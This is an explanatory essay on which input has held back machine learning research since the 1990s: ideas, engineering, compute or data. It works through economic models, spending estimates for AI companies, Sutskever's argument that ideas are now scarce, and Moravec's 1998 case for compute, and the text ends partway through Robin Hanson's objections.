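# Research bottlenecks in machine learning: ideas, engineering and compute since the 1990s

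## Ideas, engineering and compute as inputs to research

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers look for methods that learn faster, need fewer examples, or learn things that earlier methods could not. In the 1990s they built small neural networks (layers of simple arithmetic units, loosely modelled on nerve cells) that could read handwritten digits. The largest systems today are also neural networks, and they can write software and answer questions in ordinary language.

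Progress in machine learning since the 1990s has taken new ideas, a lot of engineering, and a lot of computing power (compute). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described the needs of research in similar terms. People disagree about which of the three held the field back at different times, and which holds it back now. Public funding can depend on the answer. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) points out that proposals for a National AI Research Resource in the United States would commit $2.25 billion on the belief that access to compute matters most.

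### The inputs in one small project

An idea is a change of method, architecture, objective or training procedure that somebody can write down before anyone builds it. For example, suppose two people are building a phone app that names wild flowers from photographs, and it does well on pictures taken at midday but badly on pictures taken at dusk. One of them proposes making several copies of every training picture, some darker and some yellower, so that the program stops relying on the light to identify the species.

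Engineering is the work of making the idea run. It covers code, hardware use, data pipelines, tuning and keeping large jobs stable. In this example, somebody has to get the altered copies to the processor as fast as it can use them, find out how much darkening helps before it starts to hurt, and fix the overnight job when it crashes because the disk is full. The line between ideas and engineering is sometimes blurry. Choosing how dark to make the copies is tuning, but a general rule for choosing it would count as an idea.

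To learn whether the proposal works, the pair train the program with and without the altered copies, probably several times each, since results vary by chance between runs. Those runs use compute, which one can count in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or in processor-hours.

Data is a fourth input, and sometimes it is the real limit. If a plant-identification app keeps failing on a rare orchid because its training set holds only eleven pictures of it, a faster processor will not help much, and somebody has to photograph more orchids. Gelles and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022, who reported rejecting and abandoning projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Whether data will limit the largest models is less clear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026)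 lists data among the possible bottlenecks, but also cites work suggesting that better methods mostly get more out of the data developers already have. Data is also partly a product of the other inputs, since companies now use compute to generate artificial training examples.

### Three uses of compute

Large AI companies use compute for experiments (research compute), for the final training run that produces the model they release, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Only research compute is used to test ideas, and it makes up a much larger share of compute spending than people tend to assume.

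Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, used press reports of documents for investors to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and a little under $2 billion on serving. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion. Using stock-market filings, it puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The three companies spent the rest on experiments at various sizes, artificial data, and models they never released.

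These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation could differ. Processors sit idle more often during experiments, either between runs or after a failed job, so a dollar of research probably buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. The companies' own labels don't help much either. OpenAI reportedly booked $3 billion of its 2024 spending as "training", but outsiders don't know how it separates training from research. Counting that whole sum as final training runs would overstate their cost about sixfold.

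Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and adds that customers want more compute than it has. Processor time used to serve customers is therefore unavailable for experiments, so researchers can be short of compute even inside a company that owns or rents an enormous amount of it.

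### What a bottleneck is

The bottleneck at a given time is the input that would speed up research most if it increased while the others stayed the same. Economists would call it the input with the highest marginal return. One more researcher can't be compared directly with one more processor, so it helps to compare percentage increases, such as how much faster a lab would go with 10% more researchers or 10% more processors. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage change in output for each 1% increase in that input.

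Suppose the flower project has ten proposals waiting, and each takes a night on the only processor. A second processor would double the pace, while an eleventh proposal would add nothing for now. But if the processor sits idle most of the week because neither person can think of anything worth trying, a second one would be useless, however much the first helped improve the app last year.

That last clause is where a lot of arguments about this subject go wrong. An input can account for most of the progress so far and still not be the scarce one today, because the total contribution of an input and its marginal contribution are different quantities. The respondents to the 2022 survey seem to have kept them apart. When Gelles and colleagues asked what had driven progress in AI over the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had, and 31% that better algorithms had. For the decade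 ahead the figures were 40% for compute and 53% for algorithms. There is no contradiction in answering that way. (It doesn't follow that they were right about the decade ahead. They answered before ChatGPT existed.)

### A formula for research effort

How much one input can do without the others depends on how easily it can replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a function that economists have long used for factories, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. Research effort F depends on research compute K and researchers' labour L:

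F(K, L) = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, when σ is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, so its limit, the Cobb–Douglas form K^γ·L^(1−γ), is used instead.

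Take equal weights (γ = 0.5) and start from K = L = 1, which gives F = 1 whatever σ is. With σ = 0.5 the exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). Now hold compute at 1 and add researchers:

| Researchers' labour L (compute K = 1) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
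| unlimited | 1.00 | 2.00 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0 extra researchers add nothing without extra compute, and at σ = 0.5 even an infinite number of them would only double the effort. If staff merely doubles, the results for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 differ by only about 6%. The columns diverge substantially only when one input grows far more than the other. Predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour therefore requires a good estimate of σ, and a lab that has always increased its staff and compute together has little experience on which to base one.

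The same formula shows that compute can account for all of a lab's past growth in research effort even when adding more would now help little. With σ still at 0.5, a lab with L = 10 and K = 1 has F = 1.82. If its compute grows a hundredfold while its staff stays the same, effort rises tenfold to 18.2, entirely because of compute. Doubling compute again would then raise effort by only about 5%, whereas doubling the staff would raise it by 83%. At the start, these two percentages were reversed.

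Researchers differ about σ, and some fix it in advance. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses the Cobb–Douglas form, which sets σ to 1. It also treats compute as capital that produces nothing until somebody employs it, which is consistent with that choice because effort falls to zero when L does only if σ is 1 or below. At σ = 2, a data centre with nobody in it would still do a quarter of the research. That is hard to believe when L is human labour, although the formula might still fit well over the range in which real labs operate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value below 1, but its σ is between the many tasks that make up research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four companies and got either 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on whether K stood for raw compute or for the number of experiments near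 the size of the largest models.

In the economic models, L is all labour. It includes both thinking of darkening the photographs and getting the job to finish overnight, and the same person may well do both. As they stand, the models can therefore be used to compare compute with people, but not ideas with engineering.

### From effort to progress

Effort is not yet progress. Whitfill and Wu connect the two with a growth equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

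dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. A measures the quality of methods, and it doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.

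The exponent φ measures whether ideas get harder to find as methods improve. At φ = 1, the same effort brings the same percentage improvement every year. Below 1, each further percentage point takes more effort, and above 1 it takes less. If φ were 0.5, the effort that improved methods by 10% in 2019 would improve them by less than 0.4% after that 700-fold rise. Studies of older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, estimate φ to be well below 1.

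The other exponent, λ, reflects how much a field loses when people work in parallel. Two teams may unknowingly pursue the same proposal, or one may have to wait for the other's result. At λ = 1 nothing is lost, so doubling the effort doubles the speed. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort.

Both exponents act on compute and labour alike, so neither can be used to identify which input is the bottleneck. They determine how much relieving the bottleneck helps. They also explain why a long record of steady improvement is weak evidence that nothing was scarce. If φ is below 1, steady improvement requires ever more effort, and a field could look healthy from outside while its members spent ever larger sums to offset the increasing difficulty.

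### Three ways to tell which input binds

To judge which input limits research, one can look at what people pay for each input, how they spend extra money, or what happened when one input suddenly became cheap. Each of these can mislead in a different way.

One way to identify a research bottleneck is to compare how much a company spends on each input. Suppose a company spends $60 on compute and $40 on staff, and the last dollar spent on each adds equally to research. One per cent more compute costs 60 cents and one per cent more staff costs 40 cents, so the extra compute must add one and a half times as much. In general, as Cunningham and colleagues show, if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. By this test, the input with the largest share of spending is the bottleneck in percentage terms, even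 though an extra dollar spent on it would help no more than an extra dollar spent on another input.

Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), but that includes compute for serving customers as well as for research. Epoch AI tried to split the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but could not isolate Anthropic's staff costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and note that no public figures properly break down a company's research budget.

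Better accounts would still leave some difficulties. If a company misjudges what is useful, its spending will reflect that mistake, though Cunningham and colleagues point out that the spending is still informative about what the company believes. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending this year partly reflects what it forecast last year. Whitfill and Wu worry that Nvidia's huge share of the chip market makes prices uncompetitive. The test can still work at a high price if a company can buy as many processors as it wants, because it will still buy the right amount at that price. The test fails under rationing, because a company that cannot get all the processors it wants at the going price spends less on them than they are worth to it, and its spending then understates how scarce they are.

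Asking researchers how they would spend extra money avoids some of this, because it is directly about the value of having more of each input. In 2022, Gelles and colleagues asked researchers what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current project doubled. Of those who answered, 52% would hire people, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. These results depend on who is asked. Heavy users of compute more often put compute first, according to the summary by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities, and the few organisations that train the most capable models are a tiny part of any such sample. The 52% also combines people who would hire researchers with people who would hire programmers or engineers, so it doesn't separate the need for ideas from the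 need for engineering.

Judging by their spending, companies seem to answer the question differently. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute will serve users rather than research. A bigger problem with treating spending as evidence of the bottleneck is that companies can buy processors in bulk but mostly can't buy good ideas, so a company very short of ideas might still spend its next billion dollars on compute.

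Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey that would get round this. Ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, and never mention money. In the terms of the formulas above, the answer for both together would reveal λ, and the gap between that answer and the other two would say something about σ. The weak point is precision. A manager would have to distinguish a speed-up of 33% from one of 41% by feel, and I doubt

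 that many could.

The most convincing evidence would come from a sudden fall in the price of one input while the prices of the others stayed the same. A sharp speed-up in research would then show that this input was the bottleneck, while little change would mean that something else was. The price of programming labour may be falling in this way now, because AI systems write so much of the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite two signs of this. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per person per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

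Neither figure measures research progress. Lines of code are an input to research, and an engineer with an AI assistant may simply write more of them. The world's stock of AI chips has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so faster research could be due to the added compute. If research did not speed up, engineering could still have been the bottleneck, because people can take years to learn how to use an input that used to be scarce. Even clear evidence that easier engineering sped up research would only identify the bottleneck in the years before engineering became easier, not what replaced it.

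A company could avoid these difficulties by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing what they produce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but concede that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour, by changing how much AI each team is allowed to use.

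## The case that ideas are now scarcer than compute

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of this case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. By 2025 he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He agrees that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, but argues that it has since grown so much that ideas are now scarcer.

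### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever groups compute and engineering together as the means of implementing ideas. In the 1990s, he says, people had some good ideas, but their computers allowed only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Compute has grown enormously since. Testing a new idea still requires compute, but seldom as much as the largest companies have. Many companies could therefore test a good idea now if they had one.

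This argument requires both that testing an idea takes little of the compute available and that there are few ideas worth testing. Suppose a lab has research compute C, a convincing test of one idea requires c, and the lab has n ideas worth testing. Compute is the bottleneck when n × c is greater than C. If Sutskever is right, c alone was greater than C in the 1990s, so a lab could not convincingly test even one idea. Even if each test now takes little compute, a lab with ten thousand promising ideas would still be short of processors.

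Sutskever attributes the shortage of ideas to a shift from research to scaling. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results. That changed with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the scaling laws, formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. From 2020 to 2025, companies mostly scaled up pre-training, in which a large network learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. He thinks they liked this recipe because it was a low-risk way to spend money. More data and compute reliably gave a better model, whereas the search for new ideas might produce nothing.

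Ilya Sutskever says the age of scaling ended around 2025, though he treats all his dates as approximate. He gives two reasons. The supply of text is finite, and models are already so big that he expects another hundredfold increase to make a difference without transforming anything. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he told Dwarkesh Patel. Patel pointed out that compute for experiments had also kept growing throughout the first age of research. The periods therefore describe what people thought was worth trying, and they don't show that compute was unimportant before 2020.

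Sutskever thinks scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone started doing the same thing. He says there are now more companies than ideas "by quite a bit". He answers the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything with a question he saw on Twitter: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" He grants, though, that there is some truth in the saying.

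Alternatively, people may have plenty of ideas that companies won't fund because the familiar recipe is safer. In that case, the shortage would be of money for unusual projects, and giving a company more ideas would achieve little. Sutskever's account of why companies liked scaling fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a real shortage of ideas.

Sutskever's other reason for thinking that an important idea is still missing is that models generalise much worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, though Sutskever accepts that this may be a bad example, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare us for seeing and moving. Evolution did not prepare us in this way for mathematics or programming, yet people still learn those from far fewer examples than models need. He infers that people use some learning principle that nobody has yet built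 into a machine. He acknowledges that if biological neurons do more computation than researchers think, part of the human advantage could be compute. When Patel asked what the principle might be, Sutskever said that he had opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

### Checking the hardware examples

Sutskever argues that testing an idea takes little compute, and he cites past breakthroughs that ran on modest hardware. AlexNet used two GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train most neural networks). He says the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took 8 to 64 GPUs from 2017, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. He also mentions ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition design, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

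Sutskever's figure for the Transformer holds up well. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) trained its translation models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours and the big one three and a half days. The paper reports no run on 64 GPUs. Sutskever may have been thinking of unpublished experiments, but the published results needed only the low end of his range.

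The equivalent number of current GPUs depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Vaswani and colleagues assumed 9.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second for each P100. Most training now uses 16-bit or smaller numbers, for which newer chips have special circuits. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a rated peak of about 67 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 990 trillion at 16 bits. Its successor, the B200, reaches about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits.

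| 2017 hardware | Trillion operations per second | H100s at 32 bits | H100s at 16 bits | B200s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 P100s (published runs) | 76 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 64 P100s (Sutskever's upper figure) | 608 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Sutskever's "two GPUs of today" falls between the 32-bit and 16-bit estimates of how many current GPUs would match 64 P100s. Vaswani and colleagues report using only eight P100s, which about one current GPU could replace. They estimate that training the big model took 2.3 × 10^19 operations, which an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would finish in about 16 hours.

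Testing an idea takes more than one training run, however. Vaswani and colleagues also report 18 variants of the base model, such as versions with more or fewer layers or a different way of marking word order. If each variant took about as much compute as the base model, the 20 configurations together took nearly four times the compute of the big run. That would still be only two and a half days on one H100.

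The real total was larger, since the paper's note on contributions credits one author, Niki Parmar, with evaluating "countless model variants". Such trials can add a lot. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) used about four years of GPU time for its experiments on English-to-Czech translation, roughly 23 times what its best model needed (eight GPUs for eight days). If developing the big Transformer took 23 times the compute of its final run, one H100 could do all of that work in about two weeks.

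ResNet is another example. Before it, adding layers to a deep network could make it worse, even on the images it had trained on. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues added shortcuts that carry the input to a block of layers past them unchanged, so the layers only have to learn a correction to it. They used two GPUs for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and eight for finding objects in photographs. They don't give the hardware for their main tests on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs, but *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which describes a successor to ResNet, used eight GPUs.

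The paper gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the training compute. Its deepest ImageNet network, with 152 layers, needed 11.3 billion multiply-adds to process one image. If each multiply-add counts as two operations, and training on an image takes three times as many operations as classifying it, then training for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each took up to about 10^19 operations. That is less than half the number used to train the big Transformer.

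The ResNet results also show that a test can be too small to reveal a useful idea. With 18 layers, the error on ImageNet was 27.9% with or without shortcut connections, although the network with shortcuts learned faster at first. With 34 layers, the error was 28.5% without them and 25.0% with them. A team that could only train 18 layers might have dropped the idea. But He and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the images and layers were small enough to train deep networks on two GPUs, so a well-chosen small test could have made up for the lack of compute.

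Even so, compute affected the design. For the deeper ImageNet networks, He and colleagues switched to a block that needed less computation because of "concerns on the training time that we can afford". They had enough compute to show that the idea worked but apparently would have liked more.

The o1 example is weaker. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 as a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Sutskever says only that one could argue it was "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". OpenAI gave no figure for its training compute, so outsiders can't check. Even if the new part of the training took little compute, it started from a language model whose pre-training had taken a lot. A lab without such a model would have had to pay for one before it could test the idea.

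All of these examples are successes, which is a problem for the whole argument. They suggest that c was small for ideas that worked, but we can't tell from them how many other ideas people had to test to find those, or what resources the tests took. Patel asked about this next.

### Patel's objections

Patel objected that the Transformer didn't become famous at once, and that people adopted it because it kept working as they tried it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, without the compute that the largest companies have, could tell which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer and which were brittle.

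The early history of the Transformer only partly supports Patel. BERT, which Google built on the Transformer a year after the Transformer appeared, did much to establish the design. According to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), the smaller version of BERT trained for four days on 16 of Google's own chips, and Nvidia could train a BERT model in 3.3 days on 64 V100 GPUs. At 16 bits, 64 V100s have about the same peak speed as eight H100s, which fit in a single server. The first round of validation therefore also took little compute by today's standards. The much larger models came later, and Sutskever dates the start of the age of scaling to one of them, GPT-3.

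The same paper has a better example for Patel. In 2019 a group ran an automated search for improved versions of the Transformer, which took 979 million training steps. That would have occupied a machine with eight P100s for 274,120 hours, or 31 years, about 3,260 times as long as Vaswani and colleagues spent training their big model. This estimate is probably far too high, because it assumes that every step trained a full-size model, and such searches usually work with smaller ones. But even if it is fifty times too high, the search used more compute than sixty big training runs, spread over a great many tests that each used little.

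Sutskever said that SSI has more research compute than people would guess. It had raised $3 billion. Its rivals had raised much more, but they use a lot of their compute to serve users, and they also need engineers, salespeople and researchers to work on product features. He said that SSI's disadvantage is a lot smaller after subtracting all that, and that proving something really different doesn't require the absolute maximum scale.

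Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 imply a little less, about $4.5 billion excluding the final training runs. On the same figures, serving users made up less than a third of OpenAI's compute bill, so Sutskever's first point narrows the gap only slightly.

He then argued, more convincingly, that OpenAI has to divide its compute between many projects and kinds of data. If it split that $4.5 billion equally between ten research programmes, each would get $450 million a year. If SSI made its $3 billion last four years and spent two-thirds of it on compute, it would have $500 million a year for its one programme. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a small company could match a big one's compute spending on a single programme.

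Unlike SSI, though, the big company can stop nine of its ten programmes and give all its resources to the tenth if that one starts to look promising. OpenAI's compute budget has also grown several-fold since 2024, so a comparison based on that year overstates SSI's relative position, even if much of the new money is for serving users.

None of this explains how SSI would pick the right idea out of 50. Sutskever came closest to an answer at the end of the interview, when Patel asked him about research taste. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because there is a bug, and a researcher may not be able to tell which from the results alone. To decide whether to keep debugging, Sutskever relies on a "top-down belief" about how AI should work, drawn from beauty, simplicity and the brain. A researcher with good judgement can get by with fewer experiments this way, but one who is confidently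 wrong can spend years debugging a bad idea.

### Sutskever's interests, and what he said in 2023

Sutskever has a financial interest in this argument. SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta tried to buy it, and that price makes little sense unless a company can beat much richer rivals with better ideas. He told Patel that SSI is "squarely" a company for the age of research. Companies that have bought huge numbers of processors have the opposite interest. The hardware examples are true regardless of his interest, but his claim that SSI has enough compute rests mostly on his word, since he won't say what the compute is for.

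Sutskever expressed a similar view in a 2023 interview with Patel, while he was still at OpenAI, which makes it less likely that he adopted it to suit his company. Patel asked which ideas he was eager to try but couldn't because of current hardware, and Sutskever said that hardware was "just not an issue". Asked when AI would do most AI research, he said the bottleneck was good ideas and insights. However, he was chief scientist of a company with access to Microsoft's computers, so compute may have seemed less scarce to him than to most researchers.

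In that interview, he said that thinking of whole new ideas was "a modest part of the work", and that most of it was understanding results and deciding which experiment to run next. This is milder than the title of one chapter, "New ideas are overrated", which looks like the opposite of his later position. He described AlexNet as a new understanding of very old things, and said the central advance of deep learning was seeing how much a big network could do with backpropagation, a known training method.

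The claim that "ideas are the bottleneck" can mean two things. If specific changes of method are scarce, more people proposing them might help. If the shortage is in understanding why networks behave as they do, researchers get much of that understanding from experiments, which take compute. Sutskever seemed to mean understanding in 2023, and his 2025 argument doesn't distinguish between the two.

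Another answer Sutskever gave in 2023 is harder to reconcile with his later view. Patel asked how much later deep learning would have taken off if Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever said perhaps a year, although he stressed that it was hard to tell. He expected that GPUs would have kept improving and training would have got easier, and he couldn't see how deep learning would have gone undiscovered. On that account, ideas turn up soon after the hardware is ready for them. If that were still true, the huge growth in compute since 2020 should already have produced many new ideas. His remark about scaling using up all the air could explain why it hasn't, but then the shortage comes from how companies behave and might end quickly once they start looking for new ideas.

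### An older and stronger version

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, went further than Sutskever. In a Q&A about AI on his website, he wrote that, in his opinion, computers had been fast enough decades earlier, if only we knew how to program them. On this view, compute wasn't the bottleneck even in the 1990s.

The methods that have worked since then would have been far too slow on the machines McCarthy had in mind. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, had a peak speed of about 160 million operations per second. At that speed, training the big Transformer would have taken about 4,500 years. McCarthy could reply that a much better program exists and nobody has found it. That may be true, but no success with more compute could count against it. Sutskever's version is easier to test, because he accepts that an idea needs a certain amount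 of compute and denies only that it needs as much as anyone has.

### Companies betting on new ideas

Several well-known researchers have left frontier companies to act on a belief like Sutskever's. The news site Transformer describes their bets in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Most of their new companies are working on world models or reinforcement learning, and at least one keeps its work secret.

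A world model is a system that learns how its surroundings behave, so that it can predict what an action would lead to. AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun started after leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, is betting mainly on this approach. LeCun has long argued that scaling up language models won't be enough for human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next word, whereas a JEPA system compresses what it sees into a more abstract description that leaves out unimportant detail, then predicts that description. In a video of a tree on a windy day, for example, it wouldn't have to predict the position of every leaf.

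In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to a score. Language-model companies already use it after pre-training, but some of the new companies want to rely on it much more, with little or no material chosen by people. The two approaches can also be combined, since a system with a good world model could simulate an action before taking it.

The hope is that machines will learn faster from less experience, narrowing the gap with people that Sutskever describes. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, yet they still occasionally do things that few human drivers would. The comparison is a bit unfair because new drivers have already had at least fifteen years of practice at seeing.

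There is some evidence for these ideas, but little of it comes from the new companies. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a model LeCun's team built at Meta, could move objects it had never seen when told to. World models already produce realistic images and help train self-driving cars. But simulating an action before taking it has so far worked only on fairly short, specific tasks. Transformer calls some of the alternatives to scaling largely theoretical. Sutskever said in 2025 that SSI had made "quite good progress" over the previous year, but he didn't say on what.

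The new companies are not the only ones with these ideas. Google DeepMind announced work on large world models at the start of 2025, and it has far more compute than a start-up. If DeepMind and AMI Labs both pursue world models and DeepMind succeeds first, compute would be a likely reason.

If proving an idea is as cheap as Sutskever argues, it is also unclear why anyone needs $3 billion to do it. Part of the answer is that good researchers are expensive, and that a company has to exploit its idea as well as prove it. But SSI is a poor test of whether ideas can succeed without much compute. University groups would be a better one, since they have many researchers, little pressure to release products and only modest hardware. In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that academics could well produce important insights into what AI systems can do, but that this "doesn't seem to happen that much for some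 reason". He suggested that they might not be thinking about the right problems, but a lack of compute would explain it at least as well.

### What the view predicts

If ideas are the bottleneck, companies that use the same methods should get less and less from extra compute. Sutskever expects the present approach to "go some distance and then peter out", and the big companies to all look much alike, though he thinks they could still earn enormous revenues. He forecasts a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Once somebody finds a better approach, he expects other companies to work out how to copy it, because they will at least know that something different is possible.

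Sutskever also doubts that copying researchers would help much. Patel asked him what would happen with a million copies of Sutskever on a server, and he said that returns would diminish because "you want people who think differently". So even a very large increase in the number of researchers might do little for a shortage of ideas if the new ones all thought alike.

There is little sign of a stall so far. Transformer reports that scaling still works very well, with hardly any hard evidence that it will stop soon. This doesn't refute Sutskever's prediction, because he gave no date for the stall. It is also unclear what he would count as scaling. By 2025 companies were putting a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and he said of reinforcement learning that he "wouldn't even call it scaling". If it keeps improving models, his supporters and critics can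 still disagree about whether the gains come from research or compute.

The cost of the next breakthrough would be more informative. Suppose every major company adopts some new method in a few years. If it first clearly worked in an experiment costing a few million dollars, Sutskever would be right that a small company could have found it. If it looked no better than existing methods until somebody spent a billion dollars on it, SSI would probably have discarded it with the other 49.

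## The case that compute sets the pace

Sutskever accepts that compute held research back in the 1990s. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1998 that compute had held it back since about 1960. People still make versions of his argument, but most of their evidence now comes from inside the companies that own the largest computers.

### Moravec's thirty lost years

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec claimed that AI systems improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. By his count, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second).

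| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | no figure | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

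The first AI centres had some of the largest computers of their day. Budgets shrank after early programs disappointed their funders, and when funding returned in the 1980s, it had to cover more research groups. Better chips therefore gave the field more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Once a machine that ran 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) cost only $1,000, there was no reason to buy anything slower, and the computing power available to researchers finally rose, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

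Moravec ties slow progress to limited computing power by listing what computer vision could do at each speed. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 it could track a complicated grey patch, and at 100 it could follow a road. He expected a rough sense of three-dimensional space to take 1,000 MIPS.

The best method also changed with the hardware. Carefully hand-written programs did best at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that learning from examples set them better than a programmer could. In the late 1980s, for example, programs for reading printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while on faster machines they learned unusual typefaces from samples. A researcher who compared the two approaches in 1985 could therefore have found, correctly, that learning was worse, and wrongly concluded that it would stay worse.

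Computing speed also determines which experiments people are willing to run. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few people would have started it without knowing that a proof existed.

Moravec's best evidence is chess, because he can roughly compare it with the rest of AI. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines since 1960, for the publicity. In about forty years chess programs went from hopeless to beating the world champion, while the rest of AI progressed much less. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, which Moravec equates to 3 million MIPS on an ordinary computer. He also credits "a handful of good ideas", stored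 openings and better scoring of positions, but he gives most weight to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore.

He also estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. Vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the figure at 100 million MIPS and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. That is 100 trillion instructions per second, not far above the 32-bit speed of an Nvidia H100. His forecast of computing power was therefore good, although an H100 costs much more than the $1,000 he had in mind. He expected big computers "at the factory" to do the training and smaller ones to run copies of the result. But the accuracy of his hardware forecast doesn't show that hardware was what AI lacked.

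### Hanson's objections

Chess got the big machines because its programmers had an unusually good use for them, since looking further ahead wins games. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) made a broader version of this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis because processor speed so obviously limited those fields, and had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew.

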